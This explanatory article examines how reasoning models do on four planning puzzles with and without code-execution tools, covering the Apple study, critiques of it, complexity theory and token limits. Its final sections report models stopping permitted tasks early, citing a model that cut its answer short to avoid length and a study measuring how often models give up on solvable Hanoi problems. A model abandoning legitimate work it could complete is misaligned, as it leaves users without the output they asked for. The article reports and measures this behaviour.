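# Code-execution tools for reasoning models on planning puzzles, and where they stop helping

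## The puzzles, the models and the ways to give a model a computer

A large reasoning model (LRM) is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested several LRMs on four classic planning puzzles and found that their accuracy drops to about zero once a puzzle grows past a certain size. The models had to write out every move themselves, without tools. Critics replied that models solve the same puzzles easily when they can write a program and have a computer run it. How far that is true depends on the puzzle and on which part of the work the computer does.

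Tower of Hanoi shows why the reply has force. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. A player moves one disk at a time, always the top one on its peg and never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack stands on the third peg. With three disks this takes seven moves. Number the disks from 1 (the smallest) and the pegs 0, 1 and 2, and write each move as disk, old peg, new peg:

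```
[1,0,2] [2,0,1] [1,2,1] [3,0,2] [1,1,0] [2,1,2] [1,0,2]
```

With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Yet one short Python program prints either list:

```python
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print([n, source, target])
    solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)

solve(3, 0, 2, 1)
```

To move *n* disks, the function first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves disk *n*, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Moving *n* disks therefore takes one more than twice as many moves as moving *n* − 1, for a total of $2^n - 1$. Solving the puzzle for 20 disks only requires changing the 3 in the last line to 20.

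Language models have been able to produce this program for years. In *Programming Puzzles* (2021), Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote a version of it from a prompt that never named the puzzle. But when the researchers replaced "disks" in the variable names with something less descriptive, Codex apparently stopped finding the solution, so its earlier success looks a good deal like recall.

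Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because, they argue, the standard solutions are probably in the training data, so a correct program would be weak evidence that a model can work through a problem. They compare the test to a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see the student integrate by hand. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a score that depends on writing out thousands of moves measures the ability to produce long output as well as reasoning.

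### The four puzzles

A single number, N, sets the difficulty of each puzzle in the Apple test. In Tower of Hanoi it is the number of disks.

Checker Jumping is played on a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square, or jump forward over exactly one checker of the other colour to land in it. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, so a player can't undo moves as in Tower of Hanoi, and one bad choice can make the puzzle unsolvable.

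River Crossing has N actors and N talent agents, one for each actor, who all start on the left bank with a boat and must reach the right bank. The boat cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs and three people when there are more. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat, and the revised version of the Apple study stops at five pairs.

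In Blocks World, N is the number of lettered blocks. Only the top block of a stack may move, either onto another stack or to an empty position. In the Apple version, the blocks start in alphabetical order across two stacks, and the goal is one stack that interleaves them. With four blocks, listed from bottom to top, the stacks A-B and C-D must become D-B-C-A.

This Blocks World has only three positions for stacks. In the version that planning researchers have studied for decades, the table is large enough to hold every block, as Gupta and Nau (1992) describe in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. That version can always be solved in at most two moves per block by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This method fails with three positions and more than three blocks, because the blocks don't all fit directly on the table. Gupta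 and Nau note that a limited table calls for different planning algorithms, although finding some plan, as opposed to the shortest, remains easy.

### Models, output limits and grading

The LRMs in the early tests include OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. Their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to bring out long chains of thought. Researchers can compare some of these models with close counterparts that do not think at length. DeepSeek-R1's counterpart is DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is the same model with thinking switched off. By late 2026 all of these models are several generations old.

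A model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and its provider or user limits how many it can write in one response. Both the chain of thought and the answer count toward this limit, which Shojaee and colleagues set at 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per Hanoi move, so the list of moves alone for N disks takes roughly $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens. For 12 disks that is 40,950 tokens, which fits if the chain of thought is short. For 13 disks it is 81,910, which exceeds the limit, and 20 disks would take more than ten million.

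Output limits have risen since, but each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so the gain is small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a September 2026 model, gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, which is enough for one more disk. The model can hold a million tokens in its context window, but a single answer can supply at most 128,000 of them.

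Lawsen first put the ceiling for 64,000 tokens much lower, at six or seven disks, assuming that a model rewrites the whole list after every move. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. Under the corrected estimate, the token limit alone cannot explain why most models in the Apple test failed before nine disks.

An ordinary program grades each answer. It extracts the list of moves, sets up the puzzle and replays the moves one at a time. For Tower of Hanoi, it checks that the peg numbers exist, that the old peg has a disk on it, that the named disk is on top, and that the new peg does not hold a smaller one. An answer that opens with [2,0,1] fails on that move because disk 1 is still on top of disk 2. If every move is legal, the program compares the final position with the goal. One illegal move fails the whole answer, but a legal list that reaches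 the goal passes even if it has more moves than necessary. This was true even for Blocks World, where the prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, asked for the minimum sequence of moves. The revised version of the study asks only for a sequence.

All-or-nothing grading penalizes long answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. A list of *T* tokens is then perfect with probability $p^T$. Lawsen calculates this for 10,000 tokens, about the length of the ten-disk list. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the list is perfect less than 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, less than once in 20,000 tries. Lawsen does not think this argument settles what models can do, because it assumes that they cannot notice and adapt to their own limitations. Still, the calculation shows why it might help to have something other than the model write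 the list.

### Seven ways to set the same puzzle

The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes a minimum of 1,023 moves to solve. Researchers have asked models to solve it under at least seven setups, which differ in how they divide the work between the model and the computer.

| Way of working | Stores the state | Chooses the moves | Carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Model | Model | Model, in one answer |
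| Scratchpad | Outside text memory, which the model writes | Model | Model, over several answers |
| Think-and-execute | Model | Code-like steps from the model | Model, tracing those steps |
| Program-of-thought | Interpreter | Program from the model | Interpreter, in one run |
| Agent loop | Interpreter | Program, which the model may revise | Interpreter, in many runs |
| Move-by-move interface | Puzzle environment | Model | Puzzle environment |
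| Translation for a solver | Solver | Solver | Solver |

In **direct prompting**, the model receives the rules and the starting position and writes all 1,023 moves. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* (2026) uses the narrower term "plain prompt" for a request without any guidance to reason. An LRM reasons without being asked, so direct prompting here means only that the model has no tool. By move 600, the model can work out where disk 7 is only from its own earlier text. In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive algorithm to the prompt, which gave the model the method but still left it to keep track of every step.

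A **scratchpad** breaks the job into several calls. In the set-up of Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, the model remembers nothing from one call to the next. At each call *t* it receives the puzzle *P*, instructions *D*, three worked examples *E* and the current scratchpad $S_t$, and it returns a stretch of the answer, $A_t$, together with a new scratchpad:

$$(A_t, S_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Decode}(f(P, S_t, D, E))$$

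Here *f* is the model, and Decode is a small routine that separates the two parts of its output. For ten disks, the model might write 300 moves in one call and note where every disk stands, write 300 more from that note in the next, and finish with the last 423 in a third. It signals when it is done, and the software joins the pieces. Nothing checks the notes, so if the model records disk 4 on the wrong peg, the next call starts from the wrong position. Song and colleagues allow five calls, which multiplies the room for output by five. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi, so the extra room is enough for about two more disks.

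In **think-and-execute**, introduced in *Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a model writes pseudocode for a whole type of task and then simulates running it on each case. Chae, Kim and colleagues wanted the structure of a program without relying on working code, which models often struggle to write on the spot and which may not carry over from one case to the next. On the ten-disk puzzle, the model writes something like the function above and then traces the calls itself, writing out all 1,023 printed lines. Song and colleagues group this method with their Python tools, but it uses no interpreter, so the model's output is as long as in direct prompting and it has as many chances to make a mistake.

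**Program-of-thought** dates from 2022, when Chen, Ma and colleagues used it for arithmetic and financial questions in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argue for it because a model's errors accumulate over repeated steps. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a Python loop of a few lines can repeat the addition without these errors. On Tower of Hanoi, the model writes the recursive function, the interpreter keeps track of the nested calls, and the program's output is the answer. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods* describes the usual precautions of running the code in a restricted environment and not letting it read files or wait for input.

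The model's output now hardly grows with N. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that prints the 15-disk solution, and they answered in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would have taken about 328,000. A program can also solve a puzzle without a known method, by searching for a solution. Breadth-first search lists every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This finds a shortest solution if the computer can search that far.

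An **agent loop** lets the model see what its code did. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats agent loops as a separate family from one-shot delegation to a program. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical design, in which prose reasoning, code and its output accumulate in one context. Suppose the first Hanoi program swaps two pegs in its second recursive call. Under program-of-thought, the faulty move list goes straight to the grader, but in a loop the model can replay the moves, see a large disk land on a small one, and fix the line. The loop helps only with mistakes that show up when the code runs or that the model thinks to test for.

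The **move-by-move interface** gives the model a board but no programming language. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) gives it two commands, one to move the top disk from one peg to another and one to end the game. The environment blocks illegal moves and returns the new position, and the model also sees the history of its moves. The model no longer has to remember where the disks are, but it still has to choose at least 1,023 moves, one call at a time, and it can't tell from a move being legal whether that move helps solve the puzzle.

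In **translation for a solver**, the model only describes the puzzle. The solver, an existing program, finds a plan from a formal description, usually written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). For Blocks World, Lascarides's University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Examples in PDDL*, use On(b, x) to mean that block b sits on x and Move(b, x, y) for the action of moving b from x to y, with a precondition that defines when the move is possible. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach in Logic-LM, which translates a problem from ordinary language into symbols for a logic solver.

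For the ten-disk puzzle, the model would list the disks and pegs, the starting position, the goal, and the conditions under which a disk may move. It doesn't need a method for solving the puzzle, but it must state the rules correctly. If it omits the ban on placing a larger disk on a smaller one, the solver can return a 19-move plan that moves nine disks onto the middle peg in reverse order, moves the largest to the target peg, and then stacks the nine back on top. Because of this specification error, the plan correctly solves a different puzzle, and the grader rejects it at the second move.

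## What the theory of computation predicts for each puzzle

How much a computer can help with a puzzle depends on what grows with the puzzle's size, N. "Complexity" can mean at least three such things: the number of moves in a solution, the number of positions a search might have to visit, and the length of the shortest program that solves the puzzle at every size. Shojaee and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of moves, which they call compositional depth. Lawsen objected that this confuses the length of a solution with the difficulty of finding it.

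Program length needs a qualification. Breadth-first search takes perhaps twenty lines, and with unlimited time and memory it solves all four Apple puzzles at every solvable size. By length alone, then, they are about equally simple. They differ in how soon the search becomes hopeless, and in whether a short program can also build a solution directly, without searching. Plain counting from the rules gives these figures for N = 20:

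| Puzzle | Moves in a solution | Possible positions | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1,048,575 | 3.5 billion | Recursive function |
| Checker Jumping | 440 | At most 5.7 trillion | Fixed order of colours |
| River Crossing, four-person boat | 37 | At most 2.2 trillion | Two pairs over, one pair back |
| Blocks World, Apple version | 39 | About 560 billion billion | Shift one stack, then interleave |

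Tower of Hanoi has by far the longest solution, but Blocks World has by far the most positions and one of the shortest solutions. Ranking the puzzles by solution length is therefore a poor way to predict which ones will be hard for a search program.

### Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping

In Tower of Hanoi, each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order within a peg, so N disks have $3^N$ positions. A solver doesn't need to explore them. It can move disk 1, the smallest, on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction round the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move disk 1. Most positions allow three legal moves, so Lawsen's branching factor of one, meaning one option per move, holds only for a solver that already knows this rule.

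The only real decision is where to move disk 1 first. It must go to the target peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if the number is even. A solver that chooses the wrong peg can make a thousand legal moves and end with the complete stack on the wrong peg.

The length of a Checker Jumping solution follows from the rules. Every red checker must pass every blue one, and only a jump does that, so there are exactly $N^2$ jumps. Each of the 2N checkers travels N + 1 squares, which makes 2N(N + 1) squares in all. The jumps cover $2N^2$ of them and leave 2N for slides. The total is

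$$N^2 + 2N = (N+1)^2 - 1,$$

or 15 moves for N = 3 and 195 for N = 13. Shojaee and colleagues give this as the minimum. Since no checker can move back, it is also the maximum.

The board has at most $(2N+1)!/(N!\,N!)$ arrangements, which is 140 for N = 3 and about 281 million for N = 13. Adding one checker of each colour slightly more than quadruples this bound. Some arrangements cannot occur in play, so a search visits fewer, but the bound shows how quickly the search could grow.

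A program can solve the puzzle without searching. Each position has at most two legal moves, one for each colour, so a solution is just a sequence of colours. One solution alternates colours in runs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N, then two more runs of N, then back down to 1. For N = 2, that means one red move, two blue, two red, two blue and one red. A dozen lines of code can generate the sequence for any N, but the model can write them only if it knows or discovers the pattern.

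### River Crossing

Each of the 2N people in River Crossing is on one bank or the other, and so is the boat. That gives at most $2^{2N+1}$ positions: 2,048 for five pairs and about 2.2 trillion for twenty. A simple Python program could not list that many in any reasonable time.

Most of them break the safety rule, however. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, studied the same puzzle in its medieval form, with jealous husbands in place of agents and wives in place of actors. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because some other agent is always nearby. The legal positions therefore have all the agents on the left, all of them on the right, or only complete pairs on each side. Counting these and doubling for the boat gives

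$$2\,(2^N + 2^N + 2^N - 2) = 6 \cdot 2^N - 4,$$

which is 188 for five pairs and about 6.3 million for twenty. A computer can store 6.3 million positions easily. But if the program tests every possible boatload of up to four people from each one, it makes tens of billions of checks, which is still a long wait in Python.

The last big reduction in the number of positions comes from ignoring names. Each pair has both members on the left, both on the right, only the actor on the left, or only the agent on the left. If the pairs are interchangeable, a program needs to record only how many are in each condition, which leaves $2\binom{23}{3} = 3{,}542$ positions for twenty pairs. Applying the safety rule as well leaves 6N + 2 positions for N pairs, or 122 for twenty. Efimova proves that any solution with interchangeable people can be converted into one with named people. The same twenty-pair puzzle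 therefore has 2.2 trillion positions or 122, depending on how the programmer describes it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave this case to two models with a Python tool.

Efimova also proves that six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat. The proof lists every position the travellers can reach from the start, treating positions that differ only in names as the same. For N pairs there are 2(N + 3) − 1 such positions, or 17 for six pairs, and none is the goal. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) give a more intuitive reason in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*. In the middle of a large crossing, with many people on both banks, only complete pairs can travel. A three-person boat holds only one complete pair, and a complete pair must then bring the boat back, so the group makes no progress.

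Breadth-first search gives the same result. It stops after visiting all 17 reachable positions without finding a solution, which proves that none exists if the program is correct. A model that only tries out moves can fail many times without determining whether a solution exists.

A fourth seat removes the obstacle. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 2N − 3 crossings. A program for this is a short loop, but the program depends heavily on the exact rules. Spahn and Zeilberger also studied a version in which the missionaries must outnumber the cannibals by a set margin wherever they meet. They found several strategies that each work for some group and boat sizes, but no complete rule for which cases have a solution. To handle this version, a search program needs only a small change to its safety check.

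### Blocks World: any plan or the shortest plan

With three positions, N blocks have $N!\,(N+1)(N+2)/2$ arrangements, because the blocks can be in any order and that order can be split anywhere into three stacks. That gives 360 arrangements for four blocks and about 240 million for ten, so plain breadth-first search becomes impractical soon after ten blocks.

The Apple version has only one start and one goal for each N, and a fixed recipe solves it. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D must become D-B-C-A on the first position. B goes on top of D, A moves to the empty position, and B goes back on A. This frees the first position, and D, B, C and A then move there in that order. The recipe takes seven moves here and 2N − 1 moves for any even N.

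Other starts and goals need a more general method, and Gupta and Nau give one that works on any table with room for at least three stacks. It gathers the blocks in two temporary stacks and shifts them back and forth to reach whichever block comes next. For *m* blocks this takes fewer than *m*(*m* + 1) + 2*m* moves, so fewer than 460 for twenty blocks. Finding some plan is therefore easy even on a small table.

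However, Gupta and Nau prove that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard when the table has room for every block. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that quickly solved an NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

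The difficulty comes from deadlocks. Suppose block *a* is on *c* and *b* is on *d*, and the goal is to have *a* on *d* and *b* on *c*. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to go to the table first, which adds a move. In a large problem the deadlocks overlap, and moving one block may clear several. The planner then has to find the smallest set of blocks that clears them all, and the most tempting first step can rule out the best plan. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, that step clears three of six deadlocks, but every plan that includes it takes at least 16 moves, while the best plan takes 15.

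A planner that doesn't have to find the shortest plan avoids all this. A block out of place must move at least once and never needs to move more than twice, as Gupta and Nau noted in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991), a shorter account of the same work. Moving all such blocks to the table and then building the stacks therefore takes at most twice the minimum number of moves.

The hardness result doesn't establish Lawsen's criticism of the Apple study. Lawsen argued that because the original prompt asked for the minimum sequence, a model that took it literally was working on an NP-hard problem. The main proof concerns an open table. Gupta and Nau extend it to limited tables, but there the limit is part of the problem and can be as large as the number of blocks, so the open table is one of the cases. Neither proof shows that the shortest plan is hard to find when the limit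 stays at three. NP-hardness also describes how the work grows across all possible starts and goals, whereas the Apple test has a single regular pattern.

### Puzzles with no fast program

In the sliding-tile puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into a single gap until they are in order. As in Blocks World, finding a solution is easy at any size, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. The 3 × 3 version has 181,440 solvable arrangements, which a computer can search in moments. The 4 × 4 version has about 10.5 trillion.

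Sokoban, in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but can never pull them, is harder still. Even deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. This class contains all of NP and consists of the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sokoban is hard partly because a small level can require a very long solution.

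In general planning, a problem consists of facts that are true or false and actions that change them. Deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. With *n* facts there are $2^n$ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Gupta and Nau give the example of a Blocks World with limited table space and blocks of different sizes, which includes Tower of Hanoi, so its shortest plans can be exponentially long.

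A model can easily write a correct program for Sokoban or general planning, such as breadth-first search, but nobody expects any program to be fast on every instance. Many instances are still easy. A solver may finish one Sokoban level in seconds and run for days on another of the same size.

### Two limits on writing the moves out

Without a program, the model has to write every move. Of the four Apple puzzles, only Tower of Hanoi reaches the 64,000-token output limit. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens a move, that limit allows at most 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi and 79 checkers per colour in Checker Jumping.

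Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move. At that rate, the 13-disk list takes 65,528 tokens, so the ceiling stays at 12 disks. They argue that this ceiling matches the failures in the Apple study, but most of the models failed well below it. The eight-disk list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and a model that spent 20,000 tokens on thinking would still have room for the 12-disk list.

The other limit is accumulating mistakes. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it corrects none of them, a list of *m* moves is perfect with probability $p^m$. Lawsen applies this formula to tokens, and Khan and colleagues apply it to the 8,191 moves that 13 disks require. At 99.99% accuracy per move, $0.9999^{8191} \approx 0.44$, so the model would fail more often than it succeeded. At ten tokens a move, that would require 99.999% accuracy per token.

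The chance of a perfect list falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − *p*) moves, which is 6,931 moves at 99.99% accuracy per move. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per move can write ten times as many moves with the same chance of a perfect list. That allows about ten times as many pairs in River Crossing, about three times as many checkers in Checker Jumping, and a little over three more disks in Tower of Hanoi. At 99.99% accuracy, a model would complete the 37 crossings for twenty pairs more than 99% of the time, so a model that fails on puzzles this short must be getting individual moves wrong far more often.

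Real errors are not independent. In Tower of Hanoi, a wrong first move can spoil the answer even if the model follows the pattern correctly from then on. A model may also get the pattern right in some attempts and lose it in others. Suppose half its move lists are perfect and the other half average one error per hundred moves. Its average accuracy is then 99.5% per move. At that accuracy, the formula gives it practically no chance of solving 13 disks, but it succeeds half the time. Self-correction can also raise the success rate.

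If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are. But when Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, it sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. They also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, which removes random slips in sampling, and its accuracy reached zero at eight disks instead of nine. The formula is a useful baseline for the effect of steady, random slips, but these models were not failing in that way.

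The number of positions doesn't explain the failures either. River Crossing with three pairs has 44 legal positions and an 11-move solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth move. By comparison, Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 6,561 positions. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, familiarity may also affect how well they write a program for it.

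### What an interpreter adds to a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it must answer immediately, it takes the same number of sequential steps for a large problem as for a small one. With numbers of limited precision, it can solve only problems in TC0 this way, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Theorists widely believe that TC0 excludes some simple step-by-step tasks, such as finding where five cups end up after an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

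Each Hanoi move can still be computed directly from its number. The number of the disk that moves is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move number in binary. Move 600 is 1001011000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so it moves disk 4. A similar formula gives the pegs. Some setting of a transformer's weights could therefore produce any move this way, though nothing suggests that real models do.

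A chain of thought lets a model take more than a fixed number of steps, because it can write down an intermediate result and read it back. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi et al., 2025) cites a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle solve any computationally tractable problem, provided the chain is long enough for all the steps. The result shows that such a transformer exists, but training may produce one that falls far short of it. Still, it means that for tractable problems, an interpreter mainly reduces how much text the model has to write.

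The situation is different for models with a fixed amount of memory, such as state space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts. Malach and colleagues prove that these models must fail on tasks whose number of likely answers keeps growing with problem size. A fixed memory has finitely many states, so it can produce only a limited number of different answers. Neither a chain of thought nor a single tool call helps, because the answer still has to pass through the model's own memory. With repeated tool calls and the right training examples for each task, however, a simple learning method can handle problems of any length.

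The impossibility theorem does not apply to the usual Tower of Hanoi, because each number of disks has one starting position and needs only one answer. It would apply if the starting position varied. The theorem also assumes that the model writes the final answer itself, so it does not cover program-of-thought when the interpreter's output goes straight to the grader.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, address the interpreter directly. They compare a language model that can call a deterministic tool with the same model limited to text, and prove that the tool makes some answers likely that were practically out of reach. Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes back. If a solution $y^*$ to problem *x* includes such a string, the model with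 the tool can look it up, while the text-only model has to guess:

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}.$$

With 40 bits, the guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The mathematics is correct but has little bearing on planning puzzles, because a solver can work out every move from a puzzle's rules but can't work out a random oracle's output by reasoning.

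Another theorem in the same paper bears more directly on the dispute over the Apple study. Lin and Xu count every token in the prompt, the model's output and the tool's input and output, and require the total to stay within a budget *B*. A strategy is feasible if the model has any chance of carrying it out within that budget. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but checking them one by one in prose takes many millions. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which a program fits but step-by-step prose doesn't.

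The theorem formalizes the critics' reply but leaves out most of what determines whether the reply works. "Some chance" is a very weak condition because language models normally give every possible token a probability above zero. A correct program therefore counts as feasible even if the model would write it only once in a trillion attempts. The theorem does not show whether a model will notice that the pairs in River Crossing are interchangeable, or find the colour pattern in Checker Jumping.

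The token budget also includes what the tool prints. If a program prints the 20-disk Hanoi solution back into the model's context, the million moves use about ten million tokens, just as they would if the model had written them. The program saves those tokens only if its output goes to a file or directly to the grader. Running time doesn't count toward the budget. A breadth-first search for twenty blocks takes few tokens to write, although it may have to explore hundreds of quintillions of arrangements.

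Both proofs rely on the fact that a model with a tool can choose not to use it, and so can do everything the text-only model can. The proofs don't show that it will do so in practice. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compares models' mathematical reasoning with and without a code interpreter. In one example, a model without the tool derives the minimum of an expression step by step. With the tool, it tries numbers in repeated calls and never gives the derivation the problem requires. The reasoning became less coherent as models called the tool more often, and it could go wrong even when the code ran correctly.

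## Tests without tools

Theory does not settle how trained models behave when they have to write out every move. Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models on the four puzzles: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort. They also tested the non-thinking counterparts of the first two. For each model and puzzle size, they analysed 25 answers of up to 64,000 tokens.

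They kept only answers that followed the requested format and contained a list of moves. The number of answers behind each percentage evidently varied, because DeepSeek-R1's reported accuracy of 18.2% on eight disks would mean 4.55 correct answers out of 25. The filter may also have removed answers in which a model declined to list the moves, which matters for one of the objections below.

The researchers turned to puzzles because their results on competition mathematics were ambiguous. With equal numbers of tokens, thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school exam, and better by a wider margin on the 2025 exam. Either the newer exam needs more reasoning, or the older problems had leaked into the training data. Human contestants found the 2025 exam easier, which suggests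 leakage. Researchers can increase a puzzle's size, N, without changing its rules.

### Three ranges of difficulty

A thinking model may spend as many tokens on one answer as its counterpart spends on ten. To make the comparison fair, Shojaee and colleagues gave both the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

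$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

So a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The measure is generous because someone still has to pick out the right answer, but a short program can do that for these puzzles.

The non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones, no matter how many tokens they had.

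The collapse came at very different solution lengths in different puzzles. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures are:

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 9 disks | 511 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | 59 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers per colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the same mismatch between solution length and difficulty. With thinking on, it solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Its first mistake typically came about 100 moves into ten-disk Hanoi and 40 or 50 moves into the eight-disk version, but at about the fourth move in River Crossing.

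Thinking models on average got further through their lists of moves before making a mistake than non-thinking models did, but the position of that first mistake also varied more. On the largest Hanoi and Blocks World puzzles, where both kinds scored zero, the non-thinking models sometimes made their first mistake later.

DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, and its accuracy on Blocks World puzzles with four blocks fell from 44.1% to zero. Such a large drop suggests that removing the randomness itself harmed performance, so the test is weak evidence about how reliable the model's individual moves are.

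### What happened in the chains of thought

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until near the point where their accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how well these models can use extra computation. Length alone is weak evidence for that, since a model also writes less when it produces a wrong answer early and stops there, or when it leaves out the full solution because of its length.

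The researchers used a program to extract every candidate solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while thinking, then checked each one. With one to four disks, the model usually found a correct solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones. With five to seven, its later candidates were slightly better than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any stage.

Two of the published chains show how uneven the reasoning could be. In Tower of Hanoi with two disks, the model found the three-move solution at once, then repeated it six times amid doubts about whether it had understood the goal. In River Crossing with two pairs, it rejected three legal moves for leaving an actor unprotected with another agent, although the actor's own agent was on the same bank. Its final answer did break that rule, because the third crossing took agent 2 to the bank where actor 1 was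 waiting without agent 1, but the model labelled the solution correct.

The prompt included a correct five-move solution to that same puzzle as an example of the answer format. The model could have copied it, so the length of the answer did not cause the failure.

### Objections and replies

Lawsen's comment appeared in June 2025, within days of the Apple study. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that it was meant as obvious satire. Its objections still deserve an answer because one of them was plainly right.

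That criticism concerned the unsolvable River Crossing cases, on which every model was bound to score zero. Lawsen adds that the models were penalized for correctly recognizing this, but gives no example of a model doing so. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from the later version, explaining that the puzzle's "dynamics shift" at six pairs. This wording understates the problem, since the puzzle has no solution at that size. The correction leaves their main result in place because most models had already failed at three pairs.

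Later evidence gives less support to the objection about output limits. The revised Apple paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Lawsen concedes in a revision that most collapses come "well before" the limit. Su and colleagues stopped at eight disks to avoid this dispute. They also saw Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1 collapse at about seven or eight disks when the models had to give the whole solution in one answer.

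Lawsen argues instead that the models could have continued but chose to stop. As evidence, Lawsen cites an X user who repeated the experiment and got an answer in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that only checks whether the disks reach the last peg cannot distinguish such an answer from a failed attempt.

The positions of the first errors are the main evidence against this explanation. A list that a model deliberately cuts short should be correct up to its end, but Shojaee and colleagues found mistakes in the first fifth of the list. But their published breakdown only gives the positions of errors and doesn't separate illegal moves from lists that end too soon.

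### How often models give up

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested the idea directly by giving six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The researchers counted a model as giving up if it abandoned the task on those grounds, and as lacking the ability if it attempted a full solution and got it wrong.

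| Model | Share of failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
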